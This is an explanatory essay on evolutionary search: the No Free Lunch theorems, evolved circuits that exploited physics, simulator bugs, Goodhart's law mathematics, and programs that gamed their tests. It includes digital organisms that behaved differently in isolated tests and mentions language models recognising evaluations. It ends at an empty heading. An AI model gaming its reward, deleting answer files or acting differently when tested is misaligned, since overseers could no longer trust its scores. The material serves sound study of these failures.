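Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible fitness test, so none does better than picking candidates at random. A fitness test here is any way of giving each candidate a score, and the sets of candidates and possible scores are both finite.

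To see why, suppose a test gives each of three candidates, A, B and C, a score of 0 or 1. A and B are similar, and C is different from both. Two methods each try two candidates, starting with A. The sensible method tries B next if A scored 1, and C if A scored 0. The contrary method does the reverse. The table gives the sum of the two scores that each method finds under each of the eight possible tests.

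| Scores of A, B, C | Sensible method | Contrary method |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

The sensible method wins on the two tests where A scores the same as B but not C, and loses on the two where A scores the same as C but not B. A cleverer rule wouldn't help, because whatever A scored, each untried candidate scores 1 in exactly half of the tests still possible.

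In general, let f be a fitness test, a₁ and a₂ two search methods, and d the list of scores that a method has collected after trying m different candidates. The theorem is then

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where each sum runs over all possible tests f. In the example, each of the four possible lists of two scores turns up twice under either method. Since any measure of performance depends only on the list, it makes no difference which measure one uses.

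In real problems, some tests are more likely to come up than others. A method's expected performance is therefore its average performance across all tests, with each test f weighted by P(f), the probability of meeting it. Wolpert and Macready say this depends on how well the method is "aligned" with the problems. The sensible method suits someone who mostly meets tests in which similar candidates get similar scores. The theorem gives no reason to expect such tests, so knowledge that they are common has to come from somewhere else.

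Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that the theorem is not an argument for treating all problems as equally likely, although people often read more into it than it proves. Each of Mitchell's 256 eight-bit strings can be given a score from 0 to 8, so there are 9²⁵⁶ possible tests, or about 10²⁴⁴. In nearly all of them, a string's score gives no information about its neighbours' scores, and such tests have no known use.

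Later no-free-lunch theorems apply to smaller sets of tests. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* states that, when every test in the set is equally likely, all methods tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling a test's scores among the candidates always produces another test in the set. To meet this condition, a set that contained Mitchell's test, which counts ones, would also have to contain a test that gives the top score to 01101001 and scatters the other scores at random. Igel and Toussaint think the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

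Wolpert and Macready argue that a problem's structure helps only if the designer knows what it is and chooses a method that suits it. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, replies that standard methods may already suit the problems people want to solve, so researchers needn't justify their choice afresh each time. That seems right as practical advice, but it relies on an assumption about which problems people meet, and the methods work only to the extent that the assumption is true.

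The same goes for natural evolution. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) describes it as almost certainly exploiting the structure of its own fitness landscapes, which raises doubt about how well methods copied from nature will do on "unnatural" ones. So even if evolution on Earth found intelligence easily, a search with a different encoding and environment might not. The theorem isn't evidence that evolving a mind is impossible, though, because it concerns the average over all conceivable problems, and that average doesn't show how hard this particular kind of problem is. The theorem also doesn't apply to every kind of search. Wolpert notes that in some forms of co-evolution, where populations evolve against each other, one method can be better than another without any assumption about the problems.

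### A circuit that used more than its wiring

Designers don't always know what structure they have supplied. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson describes a mid-1990s experiment in which he tested every candidate on a real chip and left out the rules engineers normally impose on circuits. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, whose logic and wiring can be changed by software. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, each of which could take signals from its four neighbours and compute any logical function of two inputs. A string of 1,800 bits configured all 100 cells. No setting could damage the chip, so he didn't have to forbid any.

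The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock or external timing components, but Thompson allowed neither. A signal passes through a cell in a few billionths of a second, whereas the tones repeat every thousandth or ten-thousandth of a second, and many people thought the task was impossible.

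Thompson started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and recorded the average output voltage. The score was essentially the difference between the averages for the two tones. Earlier experiments had failed because the test checked only whether the voltage was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, so small improvements earned nothing. Thompson also had to calibrate the measurements so that a circuit that simply passed its input to its output would score zero, because otherwise the search got stuck on such circuits.

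None of the initial circuits could do the task. The best of them put out a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit was more or less copying its input. By generation 1,100, the output stayed almost perfectly at 5 volts only for the low tone. By generation 2,800, the two responses had swapped, which made no difference to the score, and from around generation 4,100 the circuit worked without visible faults. Thompson stopped after 5,000 generations, about two weeks of testing at five seconds per candidate.

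To find which cells mattered, Thompson then fixed cells at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. It needed only 32 of the hundred. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing one of them severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. A logic gate is a group of transistors whose voltages vary continuously, though engineers treat it as either on or off. Nothing in Thompson's set-up required circuits to behave like logic, so selection could favour ones that didn't.

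The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked across the 10°C range that had occurred during the experiment, but when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows, the output was no longer perfectly steady. Moving the best circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7 per cent, although another member of the final population was within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and 100 further generations restored perfect performance. A popular retelling by Damn Interesting (2007) gives 37 working cells and adds that the circuit was unreliable on other chips. In this paper Thompson reports 32 cells and tests a move only within the same chip, though he suspected that the circuit would fail on another chip because no two chips are quite alike.

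Thompson thought his circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need, though he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong. Even if he was right, evolved hardware had apparently still found no mainstream use 25 years later, according to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*.

### An oscillator that became a radio

In a similar experiment, the surroundings supplied the signal itself. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, reports an attempt to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a regularly repeating signal. The circuits were built from ten transistors on a board of programmable switches and were meant to oscillate at 25 kHz without capacitors, which normally provide the timing. Transistor networks hardly ever oscillate by chance, so Layzell also had to reward a strong output, even if it was only noise, to get the search started.

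Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only weak signals with a rapidly changing frequency. They had apparently amplified radio waves from nearby computers. The test sampled each circuit for only two milliseconds, during which the radio signals were steady enough to earn a good score. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial and led to an open switch, whose extremely high resistance allowed the circuit to pick up very faint signals. Many of these circuits also responded when someone brought a hand close.

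A badly chosen score partly explains the radio, since the test rewarded amplification as well as oscillation. But the same score would have produced no radio in a room without radio waves, or on a board without those tracks. Layzell found that other circuits also depended on laboratory equipment. Some circuits in earlier experiments stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope, because they used it as a path to 0 volts. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. After the computer reloaded them, they worked whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order.

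Bird and Layzell see an advantage in this. They argue that a simulation could not in practice have produced the radio, because its programmer must decide which features of the world can affect a candidate, and how. Selection can use only the effects the programmer included, while in a laboratory nobody has to list them in advance. This is a good argument about sensors, and it implies that a simulated world limits what kinds of mind can evolve in it. But designers may still not know everything their simulation allows, because programs often do things nobody intended.

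### Free energy in simulated worlds

In the early 1990s, the computer artist Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. When he selected them for swimming, some moved through the water at unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small parts of their bodies. As Lehman and colleagues explain, the simulator used Euler's method, which advances time in small steps and assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each step. The resulting errors are small for slow movements but can build up for fast ones.

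A weight on a frictionless spring shows how large the effect can be. Its energy should stay constant, but Euler's method multiplies it by 1 + (hω)² at each step, where h is the length of the step and ω is the weight's angular frequency. With hω = 0.01, the energy grows by about 10 per cent over a thousand steps. If the weight swings ten times as fast, the energy grows about 21,000-fold over the same number of steps. Sims's creatures were more complicated, but the example shows why a simulator can look fine for ordinary motion and still reward twitching.

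Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Selection produced creatures with only a few cells, whose lowest parts could sink into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed them out, which made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The team fixed this by damping contact with the ground, setting a minimum size and changing how the simulator calculated its time steps.

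In other cases the faulty physics was part of the fitness test. William Punch worked with physicists to find arrangements of carbon atoms with very low energy. Their well-tested energy model supplied the score, and the search placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, got another impossible result and gave up the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues class this as a badly specified score, but it is equally a mistake about physics, because the model had worked for the arrangements physicists normally consider and the search was not restricted to those.

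Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and almost immediately got nearly perfect scores. Some candidates applied so much force that the number was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The program therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot, and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have torn the plane apart.

Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 that researchers sent in after a request for surprising results, so the stories can't show how often such things happen. They do show that the problem occurs in more than one simulator and more than one kind of task. Selection finds errors that people miss because a programmer checks a simulator on the movements she expects, while an evolutionary search tries thousands of odd ones and keeps whatever scores well.

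### The reality gap

A simulated creature that swims by exploiting rounding errors will not swim in water. Researchers call the difference between a candidate's performance in a simulator and its performance in the world the reality gap. The gap can exist even when the simulator has no bugs, because every simulator leaves things out. A candidate can also work in the world but fail in the simulator. When Bird and Layzell simulated their working oscillators, including all the stray capacitance they expected to find in the real circuits, the simulated versions did not oscillate.

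Designers could close the gap by making simulators more accurate, but this takes a lot of work and there is always something left to add. In the 1990s Nick Jakobi, also at Sussex, proposed a remedy that takes less work. The designer decides which features of the real world a robot needs for its task and models those reasonably well. The designer treats everything else in the simulator as unreliable and varies it at random from one trial to the next. A controller that depends on any of these other features will do well in some trials and badly in others, so it should lose to one that depends only on the modelled features. The designer also varies the modelled features a little, so that controllers can tolerate small errors in them. Jakobi used very crude simulations of this kind to evolve controllers that worked on real robots. One was a small wheeled robot that had to remember which side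 of a corridor a light had been on and turn that way at the next junction.

The amount of variation matters as well. Suppose a candidate that relies on some quirk of the simulator gains g points when the quirk is present and loses c points when it isn't. If the quirk is present in a fraction p of the trials, selection on the average score still favours relying on it whenever pg > (1 − p)c. If g is large enough compared with c, this holds even when noise removes the quirk from most trials. But in earlier work with Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey, Jakobi found that controllers transferred best when the simulator's noise was close to the real robot's, and less well when it was much lower or much higher.

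The same idea applies to hardware. Thompson planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well. He warned that this might not succeed, because no experiment could include every combination of conditions. Such testing may also exclude useful designs. Bird and Layzell point out that constraining the search makes circuits easier to understand but rules out the unconventional designs that made the radio possible.

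The main weakness of Jakobi's method is that designers have to know what to randomise. Anyone who knows electronics would think to vary the temperature and the chip. But the method doesn't stop a design from depending on something that stays the same in every trial because nobody thought to change it. Few engineers would have thought to vary the soldering iron, and even fewer the order in which a computer sets its switches.

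## The gap between score and quality

An evolutionary search can produce high scores without the quality its designers wanted, even in a flawless simulator. The designers may want a creature that walks well, but the program copies creatures based on a single number. A property that doesn't affect this number can spread only by luck, or because it tends to occur with a property that does.

### The Price equation

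In 1970 George Price, a chemist and science journalist who had taken up evolutionary theory, published a general formula for how a population changes from one generation to the next. Let z be any measurable property of a candidate. Let w be the candidate's share of the next generation divided by its share of the present one, so that w averages one across the population. Write Δz for the difference between a candidate and its offspring. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives the change in the average of z as

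Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The first term is the change in the average due to selection. It is the covariance of w and z, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so it depends only on how the property varies with reproductive success. It is positive when candidates with more of the property tend to leave more offspring, and negative when they tend to leave fewer. The second term is the change due to imperfect copying. It is the average difference in the property between parents and offspring, with each parent weighted by its reproductive success.

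In Mitchell's generation of four strings, the two terms of the equation are the one point that selection added to the average score and the half point that mutation took away. The roulette wheel assigned four parental places, and w is the number each string received: 2 for B, 1 each for C and D, and 0 for A. The average of w times the score is 4, and subtracting the average score of 3 gives the selection term of 1.

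Now suppose the designer cared only about ones in the last four positions. A has two of these, B three, C none and D one, an average of 1.5. The parents that the wheel picked average 1.75. Selection raised the average score by a whole point but the average quality by only a quarter of a point, because the two are only loosely correlated. If higher-quality candidates had tended to score lower, selection would usually have reduced quality.

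Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing by itself. Critics have compared it to a footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this is exactly what a child learning the game needs to know. The equation shows designers that they should check whether the better candidates in the present population are leaving more offspring. Even if score and quality went together in the starting population, selection may since have changed what the candidates are like. The check also requires another way to measure quality, at least for a sample of candidates, and if that were easy, the designers would probably have used it as the fitness test.

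### Score as quality plus error

The simplest model of the gap treats a candidate's score S as the sum of its quality Q and an error E:

S = Q + E

"Error" means everything besides quality that affects the score, from measurement noise to tricks that look deliberate. Suppose quality Q and error E are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Their sum, the score S, then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score among 1,000 candidates averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6.

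Quality and error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of a high score. The winner's expected quality is about 2.3. The thousand candidates probably include one with a quality of about 3.2, but it usually doesn't get the highest score. More generally, quality contributes an average fraction Var(Q)/(Var(Q) + Var(E)) of a high score, so if error had nine times the variance of quality, the winner's expected quality would be a tenth of its score.

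A designer who takes the winning score at face value will overestimate the winner's quality, but selection still helps, since a candidate picked at random would have an expected quality of 0. Selecting from more candidates raises the expected quality further. The highest-scoring of a million candidates scores about 6.9 on average, of which about 3.4 is quality.

The effect of the error depends on whether it is luck or a lasting feature of the candidate. If it is luck, the winner that scored 4.6 will average only 2.3 when the designer tests it again, and its offspring will not inherit the difference. If it comes from a lasting feature, such as a body shape that the test scores too highly, the winner will score 4.6 again and pass the shape on. By the Price equation, selection then raises quality and error equally fast, because both have the same covariance with reproductive success.

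### Heavy tails and Goodhart's law

An evolutionary search can produce enormous errors that would practically never happen under a normal distribution, because most candidates gain nothing from a flaw in the test while a rare one gains hundreds of points. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. One example is a power law in which that chance is proportional to 1/x²·⁵.

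The table shows how many times more likely a candidate of quality 1 is than a candidate of quality 0 to reach a given score, first with normal errors of variance 1 and then with errors that follow this power law.

| Score to reach | Normal error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 110 | 1.7 |
| 11 | 40,000 | 1.3 |

If errors are normally distributed, quality matters more as the required score rises, because each further point of error is much less likely than the last, but if errors follow a power law, quality matters less. A candidate that scores 11 almost certainly does so because of a huge error, and a candidate one point better is hardly more likely to have an error large enough to reach that score. At a score of 101, the better candidate's advantage falls to 2.5 per cent.

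Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the score required for selection rises, the average quality of the selected candidates approaches the average across all candidates. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected candidates instead rises without limit.

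Quality may improve for some time before it collapses. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyzed a case where quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the error in the score follows a power law. The error's standard deviation was only 1/256 of the quality's, so in an ordinary sample the score would look like an almost perfect measure. As selection became stricter, average quality first rose, then fell sharply and ended where it had started. The score keeps rising after quality peaks, so a designer who sees only the score can't tell when to stop.

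El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for how strict selection can safely be. With a correlation of 0.99 between score and quality, a designer should keep at least the top 14 per cent of candidates, and keeping only the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are too pessimistic for some cases. When quality also followed a power law, but with a thinner tail than the error's, the decline began only at about the top one in four million. When the error had the thinner tail, the score became a better guide as selection grew stricter, because an extraordinary score was then most likely due to extraordinary quality.

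These results are mathematical forms of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on them "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several mechanisms, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. In the mildest, "regressional" kind, score and quality are imperfectly correlated, so the winner tends to be worse than its score suggests, as in the model with normal errors. In the "extremal" kind, strong selection favors candidates outside the range where the correlation held.

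It is uncertain how often real errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two programs that rate the output of language models, and found ratings consistent with light tails. But one of their random samples contained 30,000 outputs, and a sample of that size has only about a 3 per cent chance of including an exploit that occurs once in a million outputs. They also searched deliberately for outputs with high ratings, and found only small gains.

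The assumption that error is independent of quality is also doubtful, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge. A candidate may break the test because it has no other way to score, in which case the largest errors belong to the worst candidates. They show that if the error's tail is heaviest where quality is lowest, strict enough selection can make average quality worse without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that dependence does not change the kind of effect when both quality and error have light tails. So the size of the rare errors seems to matter more than whether ordinary errors are independent of quality.

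### How an exploit spreads

So far the calculations have treated selection as picking winners from a fixed pool. An evolutionary search also copies what it finds, so an exploit needs to occur only once. Suppose that one candidate in a population of 1,000 hits on an exploit that gives it twice as many offspring as each of the others, and that its offspring inherit it. The ratio of exploiters to others starts at 1 to 999 and doubles every generation. After t generations the exploiters' share of the population is

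2ᵗ/(2ᵗ + 999)

Exploiters make up 3 per cent of the population after five generations, 51 per cent after ten and 97 per cent after fifteen. If exploiters have a quality of 0 and the others a quality of 1, average quality falls by half in the first ten generations, while the average score rises throughout. A designer who looked at twenty random candidates in the fifth generation would have roughly an even chance of seeing no exploiters, so it is better to look at the highest scorers.

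An exploit does not always take over the population. Under roulette-wheel selection, a single exploiter with an expected two offspring may have none, and its line has about a one-in-five chance of dying out. Crossover can also break the exploit apart. But mutation may produce it again, and stricter selection speeds its spread. Under truncation selection, where only the best fifth reproduce, each exploiter leaves five offspring, and a single exploiter's line grows to 625 in four generations.

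Since runs commonly last 50 generations or more, an exploit that appears early has time to displace everything else, including any candidates that were slowly getting better at the real task. Fixing the test at that point doesn't bring them back, so the designer may have to start again.

### Falling creatures and deleted answers

Karl Sims tried to evolve creatures that could move over land, scoring each one by its average speed along the ground over a simulated life of ten seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like wriggling, but according to Lehman and colleagues, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which somersaulted to keep going. The simulated physics was correct. A rigid column that topples moves its centre sideways by about half its height, so one 20 metres tall would average a metre per second without using any muscles. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle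 with its muscles switched off before measuring its speed.

Peter Krcah built on Sims's work in a different simulator and tried to breed creatures that jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced some real jumpers that were about 15 centimetres tall and got about 7 centimetres off the ground. It also occasionally produced towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start, so that a motionless tower would gain nothing.

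Some of the new creatures were very tall, and the recorded jumps were up to nearly ten times better. When Krcah watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, swinging the foot high into the air. A small creature has to jump to lift the block that starts lowest, but a tall one can lift it by falling over, so this is an extremal failure in the sense of *Embedded Agency*. Lehman and colleagues report no further fix. A score based on whichever block is lowest at each moment would have stopped this trick, but perhaps not others.

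Other examples come from GenProg, a system that uses evolutionary search to repair faulty software. It alters a program and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. In one trial, the tests for a sorting program checked that the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In other experiments, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which the researchers had stored in text files. One version deleted the files, and the test gave full marks when there was nothing to compare. Researchers in a third project limited the processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

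Deleting the files did a different kind of damage from the other two exploits. With the files gone, every candidate got a perfect score, so the one that had deleted them gained no advantage over its rivals. Selection stopped because, in terms of the Price equation, no property could then vary with reproductive success except by chance.

GenProg's scores could not exceed the total number of tests, so none of these exploits produced an enormous error in the score. Kwa and colleagues note that limiting the score prevents the collapse that heavy-tailed errors cause, but a limit doesn't help when it is easier to get a perfect score by exploiting the tests than by solving the problem. Returning an empty list takes a much smaller change than fixing a sorting program, so a search that makes random changes is likely to find that change first.

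### Patching the loopholes

The usual remedy is to find out how a candidate got its score, change the test so that the trick no longer raises the score, and run the search again. This often works. Sims went on to evolve creatures that moved over land in many other ways, and Lehman and colleagues report that changing GenProg's tests, or banning certain behaviour, eventually led to properly repaired programs in each of their examples.

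In all these cases, a person could see that the result was wrong. Anyone watching the pole could see that it toppled over instead of jumping, though it looked like a great success from the figures alone. A person could also see the flaw in a lens system that Lehman and colleagues describe. It met every formal requirement and performed twice as well as two designs that earlier work had identified as probably optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

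Sometimes it takes an expert to notice that a high-scoring solution is wrong. Marc Schoenauer used evolutionary search to work out the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions, scoring the results by a standard geological criterion. The scores were very high, and the delighted experimenters had no reason to change the test until a specialist looked at the proposed layers and saw chaotic heaps of rock that no geologist would accept.

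GenProg's developers had reported automatic repairs for 55 of 105 bugs in open-source programs. Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the repairs reported for GenProg and two similar systems in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). Most of the repairs did not pass the tests meant to validate them, a failure that mistakes in the original experiments had hidden. The overwhelming majority of the accepted repairs were incorrect and amounted to deleting part of what the program did. Deleting a feature can remove a bug along with it, and if no test uses the feature, the score doesn't drop.

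GenProg's developers value it as an existence proof that a machine could generate useful repairs for non-trivial bugs (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*). This is compatible with the re-examination, since an existence proof needs only a few good repairs. But someone deciding whether to install a particular repair needs to know whether that repair is good, and its score is poor evidence of that.

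Patching works if the remaining exploits become harder to find than a real solution, which seems to be what happened with Sims's walkers. But designers can't count the exploits they haven't thought of. The physicists who corrected their carbon model after one impossible result got another, and gave up without learning how many exploits were left. Language models that search for high scores can be harder to patch against, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) judge ad hoc patches insufficient for them in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

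Repeated patching also makes the person inspecting the results part of the fitness test. Suppose that 100 searches end in high scores, 20 through real quality and 80 through exploits. An inspector who recognises 95 per cent of exploits will reject 76 of them, so 4 of the 24 accepted results will be bad. An inspector who recognises half will reject 40, so 40 of the 60 accepted results will be bad, even though this inspector, like the first, has corrected every fault they could find.

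## Genuine ability and fakery

Krcah could see that his creature was falling over by watching it, but nobody can tell by watching a neural network whether it has learned something or found another way to score. Fakery is passing a test by relying on some feature of the test, without having the ability the test was meant to detect. The word does not imply intention. A tester can look for fakery by changing a feature that should make no difference to a candidate with the ability, then running the test again. If the score collapses, the candidate was relying on that feature.

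The philosopher Ned Block describes a human case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. However the games go, he gets one point out of two, either from a win and a loss or from two draws. That would be a superb result if he were playing himself. But if one of the grandmasters went home, Jones would have no moves to copy, while a real player could carry on with the other game.

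Jones could do this every day, so it isn't luck. The table shows how to distinguish luck, fakery and two kinds of real skill by changing one thing at a time.

| | Same test again | Irrelevant feature changed | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | Usually fails | Usually fails | Usually fails |
| Fakery | Passes | Fails | Usually fails |
| Narrow skill | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Broad skill | Passes | Passes | Passes |

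A chess program that can't play draughts has a narrow but genuine skill. Deliberate deception has no row in the table because it concerns the reasons for a candidate's behaviour and could produce more than one of these patterns. A deceiver has some idea of what an observer believes and acts to make that belief false. Jones may well be a deceiver, but a program a few dozen instructions long is not, even if its results look the same.

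Which features are irrelevant depends on the ability claimed for the candidate. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 student competition in five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by requesting a move absurdly far away. Its opponents enlarged their records of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. The network did have the ability to win that competition, but opponents that stored the board using less memory would have shown that it could not play the game well.

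The procedure can go wrong in both directions. A candidate that survives one change may still depend on something else that nobody thought to vary, as some of Layzell's circuits depended on a soldering iron. An irrelevant change can also lower the score of a candidate with real ability, so a small drop is weak evidence of fakery. It is more useful to compare the new score with the score a candidate would get without the ability.

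### Networks that ignored their food

In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) studied how a network can learn new things without overwriting old ones. They evolved networks whose connections could change during a simulated lifetime. Each network was presented with a series of food items and either ate or ignored each one. Eating a nutritious item produced a reward signal, and eating a poisonous one produced a punishment signal. The experimenters kept changing which items were poisonous, so that networks had to learn which to avoid instead of inheriting that knowledge.

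According to Lehman and colleagues, some of the high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. They seemed to be learning which items were poisonous without receiving the information that identified the items. Nutritious and poisonous items always alternated, so a network could get nearly everything right by skipping the item after a nutritious one and then eating again.

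The experimenters fixed this by putting the items in random order, which clearly separates networks that learn from those that alternate between eating and skipping. In the published design, each season has four items, two of them poisonous, and a network meets all four every day in a new order. A network that still skipped whatever followed a nutritious item it had eaten, and otherwise ate, would make the right choice 13 times in 24, or 54 per cent, averaged over the possible orders. A network that ate everything would score 50 per cent. One that tried each item once and remembered the result would make four mistakes in a lifetime of 120 choices, a score of 97 per cent.

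The missing connections were themselves useful evidence, because a network that doesn't receive an item's identity can't have learned anything about that item, whatever it scores. Most cases are harder to judge, because a network can receive the relevant information and still not use it.

### Organisms that stopped copying themselves

In a case that Lehman and colleagues call "playing dead", digital organisms passed a test by appearing less capable than they were. Charles Ofria was studying how these self-copying programs cope with high mutation rates. They could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks. To study resistance to harmful mutations separately, he wanted to prevent any mutation from speeding up copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment, and destroyed it if it was faster than its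 parent.

Copying rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria found that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so improved mutants passed the test and then copied themselves faster outside it. This behavior is fakery by the definition above, since it depends on inputs that should have been irrelevant.

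Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the normal environment. This helped, but the rates still rose, because organisms now performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time and so had a chance of not performing them during the test.

A simple example shows why this was an advantage. Suppose the task doubles an organism's rate of copying, and some mutants perform it half the time. Half of those mutants die in the test, but the rest then leave 1.5 times as many offspring per round on average. They and their descendants aren't tested again until they mutate. After two rounds, the mutant line is larger than it would have been without the task, since 0.5 × 1.5² is 1.125.

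These organisms are harder to classify because they behaved the same way inside the test and outside it, and each pass was luck. Testing every mutant ten times would catch all but one in 1,024 of those that performed the task half the time, but selection would then favour organisms that performed it less often. One that performed it 5 per cent of the time would have a 60 per cent chance of passing all ten tests, and on the same assumptions its line would be ahead after 11 rounds. More tests would slow the rise but would not prevent it.

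Ofria's final fix was to track copying rates along each line of descent and eliminate, during the run itself, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. An organism could no longer gain by behaving differently in an isolated test or by passing it once.

Researchers reported a related problem with large language models in 2025 and 2026. Some models could often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and some mentioned this in their written reasoning. The clues may include a task that is tidier than real work or a temptation that is implausibly convenient. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it. To find out whether it does, evaluators have to change the clues and compare the results, as Ofria did with his inputs, but they don't have a complete list of the clues. They can also monitor models in real use, which is closer to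 his final repair, though they may detect harm only after it has happened.

### A logic function that did evolve

Digital organisms can also evolve genuine abilities. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports experiments in Avida, which gives organisms extra processor time for performing chosen computations. The hardest of these, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. An organism that gets even one bit wrong receives no extra time for it.

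The only logical operation in Avida's instruction set is NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NANDs. For inputs a and b, one way to compute it is n = NAND(a, b), p = NAND(a, n), q = NAND(b, n), x = NAND(p, q), and EQU = NAND(x, x).

The experimenters rewarded nine functions and doubled the reward for each additional NAND that a function required. The two easiest functions doubled an organism's speed, while EQU multiplied it by 32. Every intermediate result in the recipe above is itself a rewarded function. For instance, x is a 1 wherever the two inputs differ, and computing it multiplied speed by 16. So an organism could benefit from parts of the recipe before it had all of it.

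Each population began with identical organisms that could copy themselves but perform none of the nine functions. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions earned rewards, and in none of 50 when only EQU did. The populations without intermediate rewards tried more distinct programs, an average of about 21 million each, compared with 12 million in the others. No single intermediate reward was essential. Lenski and colleagues also ran ten populations under each of 36 schemes that left out one or two of the simpler rewards, and EQU evolved in 124 of the 360.

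We have good reason to call this a genuine ability. Each position has only four possible pairs of bits. If the two input strings are random, all four pairs will appear among the 32 positions more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so a single test covers practically every case. Most abilities cannot be tested this completely. The chance of guessing all 32 bits correctly is about one in four billion.

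To see how the programs worked, Lenski and colleagues also took the first organism to perform EQU in one population and replaced each of its 60 instructions in turn with one that did nothing. Thirty-five of the replacements destroyed EQU, and 22 of those 35 instructions were also needed for simpler functions. This organism had a mechanism that failed when parts of it were removed, as expected, whereas the alternating networks had almost nothing inside them that could have done the job they seemed to be doing.

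An abrupt improvement is not a reliable sign of fakery. A single mutation gave this organism EQU. The mutation just before it had knocked out NAND and more than halved the organism's fitness, yet when the experimenters reversed that earlier mutation, EQU disappeared. A designer who watched only the scores would have seen a poor performer suddenly improve, much as a GenProg candidate did when it deleted the correct answers.

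### The cost of faking everything

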